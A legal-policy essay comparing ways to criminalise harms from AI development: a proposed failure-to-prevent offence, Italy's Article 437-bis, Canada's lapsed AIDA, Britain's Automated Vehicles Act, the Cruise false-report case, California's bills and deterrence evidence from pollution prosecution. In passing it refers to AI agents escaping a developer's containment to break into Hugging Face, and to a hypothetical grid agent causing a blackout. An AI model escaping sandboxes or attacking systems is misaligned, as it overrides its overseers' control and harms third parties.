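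That is the main practical argument for an endangerment offence, which someone commits by creating a serious danger, whether or not harm follows. Dangerous driving is one example, and Italy has now written an endangerment offence for AI. The main alternative is a failure-to-prevent offence, which a company commits when a specified harm occurs, unless it proves it had reasonable precautions in place.

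### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe is sympathetic to Weil's view that frontier developers should pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful, as keepers of wild animals do. But under that rule, a careful company and a reckless one pay the same damages for the same harm. Slabe thinks the law should also mark the reckless company's conduct as wrong, which damages alone don't do.

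Existing corporate crimes are hard to apply to the acts of AI agents because they generally require a human with a guilty mind. American courts hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. English courts look for a senior manager acting within his authority. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager. Some scholars would treat an AI's acts as the company's own, but Slabe prefers to hold the company responsible for failing to prevent the harm.

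He took the structure from Britain's offence of failure to prevent fraud, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Britain already had similar offences for bribery and for helping people to evade tax.

| Element | Failure to prevent fraud | Slabe's AI offence |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An employee, agent or other person associated with the company | An AI system |
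| What the prosecutor must prove about the act | Fraud, intended to benefit the company | Harm above a threshold set by statute, with no need for a crime or an intention |
| Which company is liable | A large organisation with which the fraudster was associated | A company that developed and deployed the system |
| What the company can prove in its defence | Reasonable procedures to prevent fraud | Reasonable precautions and due diligence to prevent such harm |

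The harm threshold determines how often prosecutors could use the offence. Hugging Face and OpenAI contained the damage from the July break-in, so a threshold of, say, $100 million might exclude the incident that prompted the proposal. A low threshold would cover many ordinary software failures but still exclude near misses.

The offence applies to a company that both developed and deployed the system. Slabe defines deployment to include internal use, so a developer could not escape liability by arguing that it was only testing the system. But if a developer publishes a model's weights and another firm runs the model, neither has clearly done both, and legislators would have to decide whether publishing counts as deployment.

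Most trials would be decided on the company's defence. Under the British fraud offence, the company has to prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, and Slabe puts the burden on the company because it holds the evidence. This creates what he describes as a negligence offence with the burden reversed, so the company loses if the evidence on precautions is evenly balanced.

A case under the British bribery offence shows how a jury might approach the question. In 2018 Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm, became the first company to argue before a jury that its anti-bribery procedures were adequate. It said a firm of about 30 people in one open-plan office did not need elaborate controls. The jury convicted it. By then the company was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

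Skansen's case also exposes a weakness in Slabe's proposal. Slabe wants a corporate offence, so the fine would still fall on shareholders and could still exceed the company's assets. He replies that a conviction puts officers' careers and reputations at risk, and that a court can order reforms. He led the introduction of workplace manslaughter laws in Australia under which officers can be imprisoned for up to 25 years, but his proposed AI offence has no equivalent penalty.

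Slabe also rejects strict criminal liability. He argues that convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that justifies using criminal law. He also worries that strict liability would discourage innovation. Society loses little if it deters some shipments of nuclear waste, because they serve one narrow purpose, but AI has many beneficial uses. He would accept strict liability in regulatory law for a missed reporting deadline or a release without a required audit.

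American law already has a comparable crime. A bank commits an offence if it wilfully fails to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty to this in 2024. Unlike that crime, Slabe's offence would not require prosecutors to prove wilfulness.

### Italy's Article 437-bis

Italy has already changed its penal code. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 added Article 437-bis, which took effect on 30 September. The new article follows Article 437, which punishes people who deliberately remove or fail to install protections against workplace accidents.

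The offence covers anyone who designs, trains, produces, sells or professionally uses a high-risk AI system. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, explains that "high-risk" has the same meaning as in the EU's AI Act. The term includes AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and most systems intended for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, recruitment, policing and border control. A general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, so much of what frontier developers do in their own laboratories may fall outside the offence.

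A defendant must have failed to adopt suitable technical measures to prevent the system from malfunctioning or being altered, or failed to adopt the necessary human oversight. The failure must also create a concrete danger to somebody's life or safety, to the public or to the security of the state. Troccoli (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici*, stresses that breaking a procedure is not enough. For example, a firm that uses a high-risk tool to sort job applications could badly neglect its safeguards without committing this crime, if the neglect created no such danger.

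The offence requires intent or gross negligence. In Italian law, intent includes foreseeing a result and accepting it, but the courts do not readily infer acceptance. After a fire killed seven workers at ThyssenKrupp's Turin steel plant in 2007, Italy's highest court treated the chief executive's responsibility for the deaths as conscious negligence rather than intent. A manager who knows of a fault but hopes it will cause no harm may likewise be grossly negligent. The draft that went to Parliament reduced the penalty for gross negligence only modestly, by between a sixth and a third, so a range of one to five years would become roughly eight months to four years and two months.

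The article also punishes tampering with a high-risk system if this creates the same kinds of danger. The government seems to have changed some penalties between the June draft, which Rinaldini describes, and the published decree, which NT+ Diritto summarises in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

| Conduct | What it endangers | Prison term in the draft | Prison term in the decree |
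|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting safeguards | An individual's life or safety | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Omitting safeguards | Public safety | 2 to 8 years | 1 to 5 years |
| Omitting safeguards | State security | 2 to 8 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Tampering | An individual's life or safety | 2 to 6 years | 2 to 6 years |
| Tampering | Public safety | 3 to 10 years | 2 to 6 years |
| Tampering | State security | 3 to 10 years | 3 to 10 years |

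Studio Cataldi's *IA*, another summary of the published decree, also mentions a higher penalty for omissions only where state security is at risk. If both summaries are exact, a developer whose negligence endangers a whole city faces the same maximum penalty as one whose negligence endangers a single patient. Rinaldini notes another late change, a separate rule for professional users who intentionally neglect human oversight. Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal*, published after the cabinet's final approval in August, reported that gross negligence remained in the text.

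Companies are liable too, under a 2001 law that penalises them for a list of crimes. The offender must be one of the company's managers or staff and have acted in its interest or to its advantage. According to Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*, saving money on safety checks or getting to market sooner can count as an advantage. Prosecutors can pursue the company even if they never identify the individual, which could matter when dozens of engineers worked on one system. The company can defend itself by showing that it had adopted and properly applied a compliance programme, so Italian law already has a defence close to Slabe's.

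The fine is small. The draft set it at 600 to 1,000 "quotas", the units Italian courts use for corporate fines, and a quota is normally worth between €258 and €1,549. The maximum is therefore about €1.5 million, a tenth of the €15 million that the AI Act allows as an administrative fine for breaches of the main duties on high-risk systems. A court could also suspend licences, bar the company from public contracts and subsidies, and stop it advertising, though the drafters deliberately left out a complete ban on doing business. For a large developer, the prison terms and these restrictions matter far more than the fine.

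### Canada's lapsed offences and outright bans

Canada's government proposed a narrower crime in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which it introduced in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It would have made it an offence to make an AI system available while knowing that its use was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial property damage, or while being reckless about that risk. The offence would have applied only if the system's use then caused such harm or damage. A company would have faced a fine of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and an individual up to five years less a day in prison.

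Canadian prosecutors would thus have had to prove both a guilty mind and actual harm. Slabe's offence requires harm but also requires the company to disprove fault, while the Italian article requires fault and a danger. The Canadian offence also applied only to systems made available for use, which would probably have excluded an internal test like OpenAI's. A separate offence in the bill, for breaches of its regulatory duties, carried lower fines and allowed a due diligence defence.

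Legislators can also ban a kind of AI development. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison. A broader Tennessee bill, introduced that December, would have made it a Class A felony, which carries at least 15 years, to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide, form an emotional relationship with a user or simulate a human being.

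Under a ban, the prosecutor has to prove only that the defendant knowingly built the forbidden thing, so the court doesn't have to decide how much care was enough. This works well when the thing has no legitimate use, as with the British offence, but the Tennessee wording could have covered an ordinary voice assistant. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental work, would face the same drafting problem, because a prosecutor would need a test to distinguish forbidden training runs from permitted ones. The public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for such a ban but proposed no penalties.

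### One containment fault under two laws

In a hypothetical case, a developer is building an agent to keep an Italian city's electricity supply stable. It counts as high-risk because it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. In March an engineer reports that a faulty gateway lets the test version send commands to live substations. A manager reads the report, learns that the repair would take three weeks, and postpones it until after the June launch, while testing continues. Suppose Slabe's offence is also in force, with a harm threshold of $10 million.

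| What happens next | Article 437-bis | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor finds the fault in May, before the agent has sent any commands | Probably a crime by the manager, if the danger was concrete | No crime, because there was no harm |
| In April the agent cuts off power for nine hours and causes $60 million in losses | Probably a crime by the manager, and the company is liable too | The company is guilty unless it proves reasonable precautions, and the engineer's report makes that very hard |
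| The same blackout follows, but nobody had noticed the fault and two outside tests had missed it | Probably no crime, because gross negligence is hard to prove | The company must prove its defence, and the tests help it |
| The developer ignored the engineer's report, but the agent is a general-purpose coding assistant that breaks into another firm and causes $60 million in losses | Probably no crime, because the system is not high-risk | The company is guilty unless it proves reasonable precautions |

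The Italian offence allows prosecutors to act in May, before the blackout. They would have to show that the agent could have cut the power, perhaps by having experts reproduce the fault. Slabe's offence doesn't require them to prove this separately, because it applies only after the blackout has happened.

The manager can go to prison under Article 437-bis, whereas only the company can be convicted under Slabe's offence. However, Slabe's offence covers the coding assistant, which most resembles the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

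### Vagueness, useful work and bad luck

Technology companies have objected most strongly to the vagueness of the Italian offence. Meta's *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act* (2026), a July submission to the Chamber of Deputies, argued that no developer can know in advance which technical measures a judge will consider adequate. The draft decree cited no technical standards and did not protect companies that had followed the AI Act from prosecution. Meta also complained that "alteration" was undefined and might include routine software updates. The timing makes the problem worse, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The Italian crime therefore took effect 14 months before the rules that would help to define it.

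Defenders can point out that criminal law often relies on open standards. A court trying a surgeon for gross negligence has to decide what competent surgeons do, and the Italian drafters borrowed their threshold from medical law. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI*, discussing the June draft, suggests that judges could consider the defendant's role, how thoroughly the system had been tested and how novel it was. These factors are better at protecting engineers who work at the limits of what is known than at telling them beforehand what the law requires. The objection to open standards is much weaker when the company's own engineers identified the danger and proposed a repair, as in the invented case.

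As a remedy, Meta proposed limiting the crime to breaches of a specific duty that the AI Act places on the defendant. That would give developers fair warning, but a newly discovered danger would fall outside the criminal law until regulators wrote a rule about it. Meta also wanted criminal liability only for the most serious intentional conduct, with administrative measures for everything else. Its submission somewhat overstated the draft's severity by giving the penalty as three to ten years, a range that applied only to the gravest form of tampering.

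A second worry is that the threat of prison will discourage useful work. Meta warned that companies might limit what their systems can do in Italy if engineers and compliance staff risk prison, and that a company could be prosecuted there for conduct that is acceptable in the other 26 member states. Meta said that only Denmark had also adopted criminal provisions, and that it had limited them to fines. Decode39 reported that foreign executives may also be thinking of Mauro Moretti, the former head of Italy's state railways, who was convicted over a 2009 rail disaster at Viareggio. Meta has an obvious interest in lighter penalties, and the law is only two months old, so it is too early to tell whether companies will withdraw features.

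Rinaldini answers part of this concern by noting that the Italian crime excludes most technical errors and every system that is not high-risk. Slabe similarly says that labs that take safety seriously would have little to worry about, and he expects few convictions. He aims to change how developers behave before anything goes wrong. Yet Rinaldini also fears that courts will stretch gross negligence until it becomes strict liability in practice, which would drive the most cautious companies out of the market first.

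The wrong people may also go to prison. The case for personal liability depends on prosecutors charging the people who make the decisions, but Article 437-bis applies to anyone involved in designing or training a system. An engineer whose name is on the faulty code is easier to identify than an executive who set an impossible launch date. Meta's suggestion of basing liability on actual control over the system would help, and it would also bring the law closer to the argument for it.

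The objection about bad luck applies mainly to Slabe's offence. Two developers may leave the same fault unrepaired for the same month, but only the one whose agent escapes gets a criminal record. Criminal law allows some luck of this kind, for instance by punishing a dangerous driver more severely if a pedestrian dies. Slabe's defence also lets a careful company avoid conviction by proving its precautions, so luck would probably matter mostly in deciding which careless companies are punished.

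That protects a careful company only to the extent that jurors can judge its precautions fairly after a disaster. Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in 1975 showed that people who know how events turned out overestimate how predictable the outcome was. A jury that has heard about a nine-hour blackout may doubt that two outside tests were enough, and under Slabe's offence the company bears the burden of persuading it that they were. An endangerment offence depends less on luck because it treats both developers alike. But prosecutors would then have to find the fault at the developer whose agent never escaped, with no victim to report it.

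## The case for prosecuting lies, concealment and defiance

Supporters of a middle position would leave accidents, even serious ones, to the regulator and prosecute companies that lie to it, hide evidence from it or ignore its orders. An AI developer would face trial for falsifying test results, deleting logs, punishing whistleblowers or running a model after an order to stop. A developer whose carelessness let an AI agent escape would face fines and orders instead of a trial, if it told the truth about what happened.

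Safety regulators can see little for themselves, so they rely on companies to report honestly. American pollution law is largely an honour system, as Uhlmann explains in *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime* (2014). A factory applies for a permit, measures its own discharges and reports the results. If it falsifies them, the illegal pollution goes unnoticed, and officials writing other factories' permits misjudge how much more waste the river can take. AI regulators depend on companies at least as much. A developer tests its own models on its own computers, and inspectors have no equivalent of sampling the river downstream. California says its count of OpenAI's containment failures comes from the company's own admissions.

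Concealment also weakens every other sanction, because it lowers the chance of getting caught. Suppose a regulator discovers half of all violations by companies that keep honest records, but only one in 20 by companies that falsify them. With a $10 million fine, the expected penalty is $5 million for a violator with honest records and $500,000 for one that falsifies them. Removing this $4.5 million advantage would take an additional $90 million penalty for lying (0.05 × $90 million = $4.5 million). Economists favour criminal law where detection is this unlikely, and a company that falsifies its records makes detection unlikely deliberately.

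Prosecuting defiance is easier to justify. A company that ignores a stop order can't complain that the rule was vague, and another fine may not deter it. Even President Trump's 2025 order on overcriminalisation leaves room for prosecuting wilful violations.

### What American prosecutors charge

David Uhlmann, a law professor, previously spent 17 years prosecuting environmental crimes at the US Justice Department, seven of them as head of its specialist section. Congress gave those prosecutors wide discretion. Almost any knowing breach of a pollution permit can be a crime, even a failure to keep a document for long enough, and prosecutors usually need to prove only that the defendant knew what he was doing, not that he knew it was illegal. Uhlmann proposed that prosecutors bring charges only in cases with at least one of four aggravating factors. He then studied whether they already worked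 that way.

Over three years, 120 law students read the court documents for 864 defendants in 664 cases. Federal prosecutors had charged these people and companies with pollution crimes or related offences from 2005 through 2010, after Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigations. Uhlmann left out state prosecutions, cases that concerned only wildlife, and a few with missing documents. At least three students examined each defendant, and supervisors settled disagreements and reviewed every case twice more. Co-defendants normally received the same codes, because one person's conduct can lead a prosecutor to charge the whole group.

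| Aggravating factor | What the students counted | Defendants | Share of 864 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant harm | Death or serious injury, animal deaths or other ecological damage, a clean-up costing over $100,000, an evacuation or emergency response, or a charge of endangering people | 144 | 17% |
| Deception | Deceit in committing the violation, false reports or records, or a cover-up | 545 | 63% |
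| Operating outside the regulatory system | Making no effort to comply, for example by never getting a permit | 287 | 33% |
| Repeated violations | Violations that went on for more than one day | 679 | 79% |

At least one factor applied to 828 defendants (96 percent), and two or more applied to 74 percent. Repetition was the most common but seldom appeared alone, and 88 percent of defendants had at least one of the other three. Many defendants had deceived in more than one way. The students found false reports or records for 336 defendants, deceit in the violation itself (such as a hidden pipe that bypassed the treatment equipment) for 313, and a cover-up for 209.

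The low figure for harm depends on a narrow definition, so it gives the middle position less support than it seems to. Uhlmann excluded cases in which the pollution merely might have hurt someone, unless prosecutors had charged endangerment. He estimated that counting every potential contamination would have raised the share to 73 percent. He would also keep serious harm as a ground for prosecution, so he doesn't fully hold the middle position. But he warns that outrage over deaths can overwhelm judgement about whether a defendant was culpable enough to charge.

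His findings on negligence are more useful for the AI debate. The Clean Water Act makes ordinary negligence a crime, and prosecutors charged 129 defendants with it. Uhlmann found that 62 of them had acted intentionally and that 15 also faced charges for knowing violations. Another 19 had caused significant harm, and 21 had deceived someone. The remaining 12 were simply negligent, seven of them on a single day. Prosecutors could charge honest carelessness as a crime but rarely did.

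Prosecutors rarely brought criminal charges for environmental violations, compared with how often regulators acted. In 2010, the EPA issued 1,802 administrative penalty orders, the Justice Department filed 172 civil suits on its behalf, and 157 defendants faced criminal charges.

Uhlmann could describe the cases prosecutors brought but not why they chose them, because decisions not to prosecute are secret. Suppose prosecutors charged 100 suspects, 63 of whom had lied, and declined to charge another 100. If 63 of the others had also lied, lying made no difference to the decision. If only seven of the others had lied, prosecutors charged 90 percent of the liars (63 of 70) and 28 percent of everyone else (37 of 130). The published figure of 63 percent is consistent with both possibilities. Uhlmann couldn't compare these cases with civil ones either, because most civil cases end in settlements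 that give too little detail about the conduct. He expects that many civil cases also involve harm or repetition, whereas in his experience deception usually leads to a criminal referral. His experience as a prosecutor gives this view some weight, but he did not test it with data.

The coding also has weaknesses. The students relied on documents written by prosecutors, who have good reason to emphasise deceit. Uhlmann ran the specialist section until 2007, so he had approved some of the charging decisions he was studying. He also measured defiance only indirectly. He had wanted to count factories that kept breaking the law after regulators intervened, but the court papers seldom mentioned earlier enforcement, so he counted days of violation instead. A two-day spill therefore counts as "repeated" even if nobody had warned the company.

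Prosecutors might not be as willing to charge a frontier developer. Uhlmann cites a study by Jeremy Firestone, covering 1990 to 1997, which suggested that the EPA treated violations as crimes more readily when the violator was a small firm than when it was one of the country's 500 largest.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopts much of the middle position. When a self-driving car runs a red light, the company behind it does not face the charges that a human driver would. The regulator can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the car's authorisation. But section 24 makes it a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold it.

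The first two offences apply to authorised self-driving entities, licensed operators and anyone applying to become either. An authorised self-driving entity puts a vehicle forward for approval and is responsible for how it drives. A licensed operator oversees journeys in which nobody aboard has to be ready to take over. The first offence is giving the government false or misleading safety information, and the second is failing to supply safety information that a regulation or official notice requires. Information counts as safety information if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The third offence applies to anyone, including a junior engineer, who destroys, alters or suppresses required safety information to keep accurate information from the government. Each offence carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

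Under the British act, prosecutors do not have to prove that the company knew its information was false. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. Slabe's proposed AI offence reverses the burden of proof in the same way, but for harm caused by an AI system rather than for false information given to a regulator. Someone accused of destroying evidence has no such defence, because the prosecution must already prove intent.

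The maximum rises to 14 years if someone dies or suffers serious injury. The link between the lie and the injury is looser than in an ordinary homicide case. The law requires only that the correct information would have disclosed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind then happened. The defendant has a defence to the aggravated charge if they prove that the original offence no longer significantly affected the risk by the time of the incident, for instance because the company had repaired the fault.

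A senior manager also commits the basic offence if he consents to the company's crime or connives in it. The company must nominate a person responsible for the information, and that person is guilty whenever the information breaks section 24, unless he proves that he personally took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The company's own diligence doesn't protect him, so a court could in principle acquit the company and convict the employee who signed. This gives the employee a strong reason to ask questions before signing.

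The act's rules on evidence also treat lies differently from accidents. Investigators can require employees to attend an interview, and refusing to answer without a reasonable excuse is a crime. Prosecutors generally can't use the answers against the person who gave them, except in a case about false or withheld safety information. If an engineer admits a mistake in an interview, prosecutors generally can't use the admission at his trial over the crash, but if he lies about the mistake, they can use what he said to prosecute him for lying.

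The design comes from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that advise on law reform. In a summary, the commissions said they wanted a "no-blame safety culture that learns from mistakes", and thought regulatory sanctions would promote it better than copying the criminal law for drivers. But regulators would rely heavily on what companies told them about safety, before and after approval, so dishonesty would undermine the whole process.

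Their first proposal for managers was harsher because it followed Britain's 1974 workplace safety act, under which directors can be guilty through neglect. Several developers objected that this might catch directors who had little role in safety while missing the technical specialists who knew most. The commissions broadened the definition of a senior manager to include people who run the safety work, but dropped neglect, so prosecutors must show that a manager knew of the wrongdoing or turned a blind eye. They kept the stricter rule for the nominated person because that person has far better access to the facts than a prosecutor does, and because they thought the public would expect it.

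They also explained the looser test of causation with an example. A company hides two tests, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian, in which its car's sensors worked badly at night. If the car later hits a tree in the dark because of the same problem and kills its passengers, the aggravated offence should apply, even though neither hidden test involved a tree. It should not apply to a death in daylight. An AI law could use the same test. If a developer hid tests in which its agents escaped from one sandbox, prosecutors would not have to show that the agents later escaped from another by exactly the same route.

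The offences had not taken effect by late July 2026, so there are no convictions to learn from. Ministers had brought only parts of the act into force. The first were changes to the law on tampering with vehicles, in January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. A permit scheme for driverless passenger services followed in May. Much of the rest still depended on further regulations, according to Simmons & Simmons's *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

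### The Cruise crash report

American prosecutors have already used general criminal law against a driverless-car company. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

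Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what happened next. On a video call the following morning, Cruise employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems prevented that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that left out the dragging, even though the report had to include what happened after the collision. The company sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in a second report ten days after the crash.

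Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. In November 2024 the company admitted the charge and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. If it breaks the agreement, prosecutors can take the charge to trial. The charge named only the company, which prosecutors credited for cooperating and for parting with the employees it had found responsible.

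Regulators did far more damage to Cruise than prosecutors. California revoked its permit and the company stopped all operations, as Transport Topics reported in *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, and a state commission fined it $112,500 over allegations of a cover-up. Two months before the crash, California had allowed Cruise to run its taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours, and General Motors was projecting $1 billion in revenue from the business by 2025, according to Fortune (2024). The criminal fine equalled less than five hours of that revenue. General Motors replaced Cruise's managers and scaled back its plans. In December 2024, a month after the settlement, it stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the remaining work into its own driver-assistance programme.

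Defenders of fines and orders can therefore cite Cruise too, since losing a permit hurt it more than a criminal charge did. But the regulators were severe partly because Cruise lied. California cited misrepresentation of safety information as one of its grounds for acting against the permit. Without the false account, regulators would have been dealing with a car that reacted badly to a collision a human driver started, the kind of failure they can correct with a recall.

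Cruise is also a fairly mild example of concealment, because the agency received the complete video of the dragging within a day. Companies can pay much more for longer deceptions. In 2014 the U.S. Department of Justice charged Toyota with wire fraud for misleading consumers about two safety problems in its cars, and Toyota paid $1.2 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement.

Prosecutors charged Cruise without a special law for self-driving cars. Many of the charges in Uhlmann's sample were also for general federal crimes, with 170 defendants charged with false statements and 72 with obstruction. A frontier developer that lied to a federal agency about a model could face the same charges today. Concealment is harder to prosecute, because silence is generally a crime only if the company had a duty to speak. Cruise had to report its crash the next day, but OpenAI may have had no such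 duty after the Hugging Face break-in.

### California's perjury clause

California nearly created a criminal penalty for false AI safety statements in 2024. Early versions of SB 1047 would have required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, to a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division that they were complying with the bill.

Perjury in California means wilfully stating something important as true while knowing it is false. An engineer who tested a model carefully and reached the wrong conclusion would not have committed perjury. Opponents of the state's AI safety bill nevertheless warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the meaning of perjury among the four most significant points that opponents misrepresented.

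Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed the clause in August 2024. His amendments replaced the certificate with an ordinary "statement of compliance", which developers would send to the attorney general. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presented the changes as a response to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for the bill. Wiener's office said that opponents had misrepresented the clause, and argued that a civil penalty would deter lying well enough. The bill's supporters gave up the criminal penalty without conceding that it was wrong in principle, but the governor still vetoed the bill in September.

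The replacement would probably not have deterred much. According to Calvin, the same amendments limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. A developer whose lie was discovered before anything went wrong might have paid nothing under the bill, although Calvin noted that existing law on giving false documents to public agencies would still apply.

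Legislators softened the successor bill, SB 53, in a similar way. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption protects honest mistakes, much as the knowledge requirement in perjury would have. But a developer that deliberately lies to protect a product worth billions faces the same $1 million cap.

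### The honest but reckless developer

Supporters of an endangerment offence can object that the middle position lets the most dangerous conduct escape prosecution if the company is open about it. Suppose the manager in the hypothetical Italian case, who put off repairing the power-grid agent's faulty gateway, had sent the engineer's report to the regulator the same day, with a note that testing would continue. He would not have lied to anyone or defied an order. If the agent then cut off the power, the company would pay a fine, but he would not be prosecuted.

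The usual reply is that an honest report lets officials order the company to disconnect the agent, and the manager commits a crime if he defies them. This works only if officials have the power to give that order and enough time to use it. California's attorney general would have to go to court first, and the Hugging Face attack was over within days. The FRONTIER Act's July text would allow a suspension only for catastrophic risks, and a nine-hour blackout that cost $60 million would probably fall below its threshold. When a serious danger falls below that threshold or develops too quickly for officials to act, an honest manager would avoid prosecution while the city remained at risk.

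The position may also reward developers for knowing less. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of finding a fault that the developer must report, and that fixing the fault would delay a launch at a cost of $20 million. The developer has three options:

- It can run the test and report honestly, at an average cost of $1 million + 0.3 × $20 million, or $7 million.
- It can run the test and hide a bad result, which costs $1 million plus the expected punishment for lying.
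- It can skip the test, which costs nothing unless the law requires the test or harm follows.

A severe penalty for lying keeps developers from hiding a test result, but it also makes skipping the test more attractive. To prevent that, legislators have to require the test and make skipping it cost more than $7 million on average. SB 53's penalty cap is far too low for that. Developers can also protect themselves with vague language, since a promise to take "appropriate measures" is very hard to prove false.

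The British offences deal with part of this problem. A company that gives the regulator false information because it never checked will struggle to prove due diligence, and the nominated person can't plead ignorance if he made no effort to find out. American courts can also treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, though prosecutors have to prove it was deliberate. Neither rule covers a company that runs no test and makes no claim about the result.

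That is less of a problem in Britain, because a self-driving car needs authorisation before it can legally drive itself on the road. The Law Commissions' scheme requires the company to submit a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, so a company that has avoided collecting evidence has nothing to submit. American AI developers can release a model without anyone's permission. The MONITOR Act's proposed licence would change this for the most advanced models, but a licence to release a model might not cover internal tests like the ones that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

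## Evidence from pollution on whether prosecution deters

Each of the three positions relies on a claim about deterrence. Supporters of an endangerment offence expect the threat of prison to change what managers do, while defenders of fines expect cheaper penalties to deter most of the same conduct. Pollution is a good test of these claims because governments have fined and prosecuted polluters for decades, and illegal dumping, like skipping a safety test, usually saves the offender money. The evidence suggests that prosecution deters some pollution. Whether it deters more than fines is unknown, because none of the main studies compared the two directly.

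### Why deterrence is hard to measure

Researchers can count only recorded offences. Suppose people in one county dump waste illegally 100 times a year and the police record 20 cases. The police then step up patrols and record 40 percent of cases, and the greater risk of being caught cuts dumping to 70 cases a year. Recorded cases rise from 20 to 28, although dumping has fallen by 30 percent. Mazzanti, Nicolli and Zoli may have seen this effect in Italian provinces, where recorded illegal disposal rose with enforcement at first and fell only once the level of controls was fairly high.

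Many environmental offences probably go undetected. Ecornet's *Development and status of environmental crime in Germany* reports that German police named a suspect in 58 to 62 percent of known environmental offences every year from 2010 to 2020, but these figures exclude offences the police never hear of. *The Economics of Environmental Crime* (Almer, 2009) cites an older estimate that put the overall risk of detection at 10 to 40 percent.

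Causation also runs both ways, because more dumping may lead prosecutors to bring more cases and judges to pass harsher sentences. A researcher who only compared counties would then find the most prosecution where there was the most crime, and might wrongly conclude that prosecution does not deter.

### Waste crime in Germany

In *The Sopranos redux*, Almer and Goeschl (2015) tried to get around these problems with records of illegal waste disposal from the 44 counties of Baden-Württemberg, a rich industrial state in south-west Germany, for 1995 to 2005. On average, the police named a suspect in 67 percent of recorded cases, 52 percent of those suspects went to trial, and the courts convicted 74 percent of the people tried. Only 5 percent of those convicted received a heavy fine, and 3 percent a prison sentence.

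Almer and Goeschl compared each county with itself in other years, after removing changes that affected the whole state. They also accounted for bad years tending to follow bad years. In some versions, they used earlier data to isolate changes in enforcement that the current level of crime could not have caused.

Almer and Goeschl found that recorded dumping fell when a larger share of suspects stood trial, and the year after courts sent a larger share of convicted offenders to prison. Recorded cases fell by 0.14 to 0.46 percent for each percentage point rise in the trial rate (from 52 to 53 percent, for example), and by 0.7 to 1 percent for each percentage point rise in the previous year's prison rate. They call these figures elasticities, but an elasticity is normally the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one percent change in another. Converted to that meaning at the average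 rates, the elasticities are about −0.07 to −0.24 for trials and only −0.02 to −0.03 for prison.

The effects are small in absolute terms. The average county recorded about nine cases a year per 100,000 people, so a county of 240,000 would have had about 22. Almer and Goeschl calculate that raising the trial rate by 34 percentage points, one standard deviation within a county, would prevent one to two cases a year. Raising the prison rate by one standard deviation, or 6 percentage points, would prevent about one.

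Each prison sentence appears to prevent more cases than each trial does. In the county with 22 cases, assuming one suspect per case, a 34-point rise in the trial rate would mean about five extra trials a year, each preventing between 0.2 and 0.4 of a case. A 6-point rise in the prison rate would mean roughly one extra prison sentence every three years, each preventing two or three cases. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it fits the theory that a few severe punishments can influence many people. Almer and Goeschl also estimated larger cumulative effects over five years, with 1.7 percent fewer cases for each one-point rise in the trial rate and 5.3 percent fewer for each one-point rise in the prison rate.

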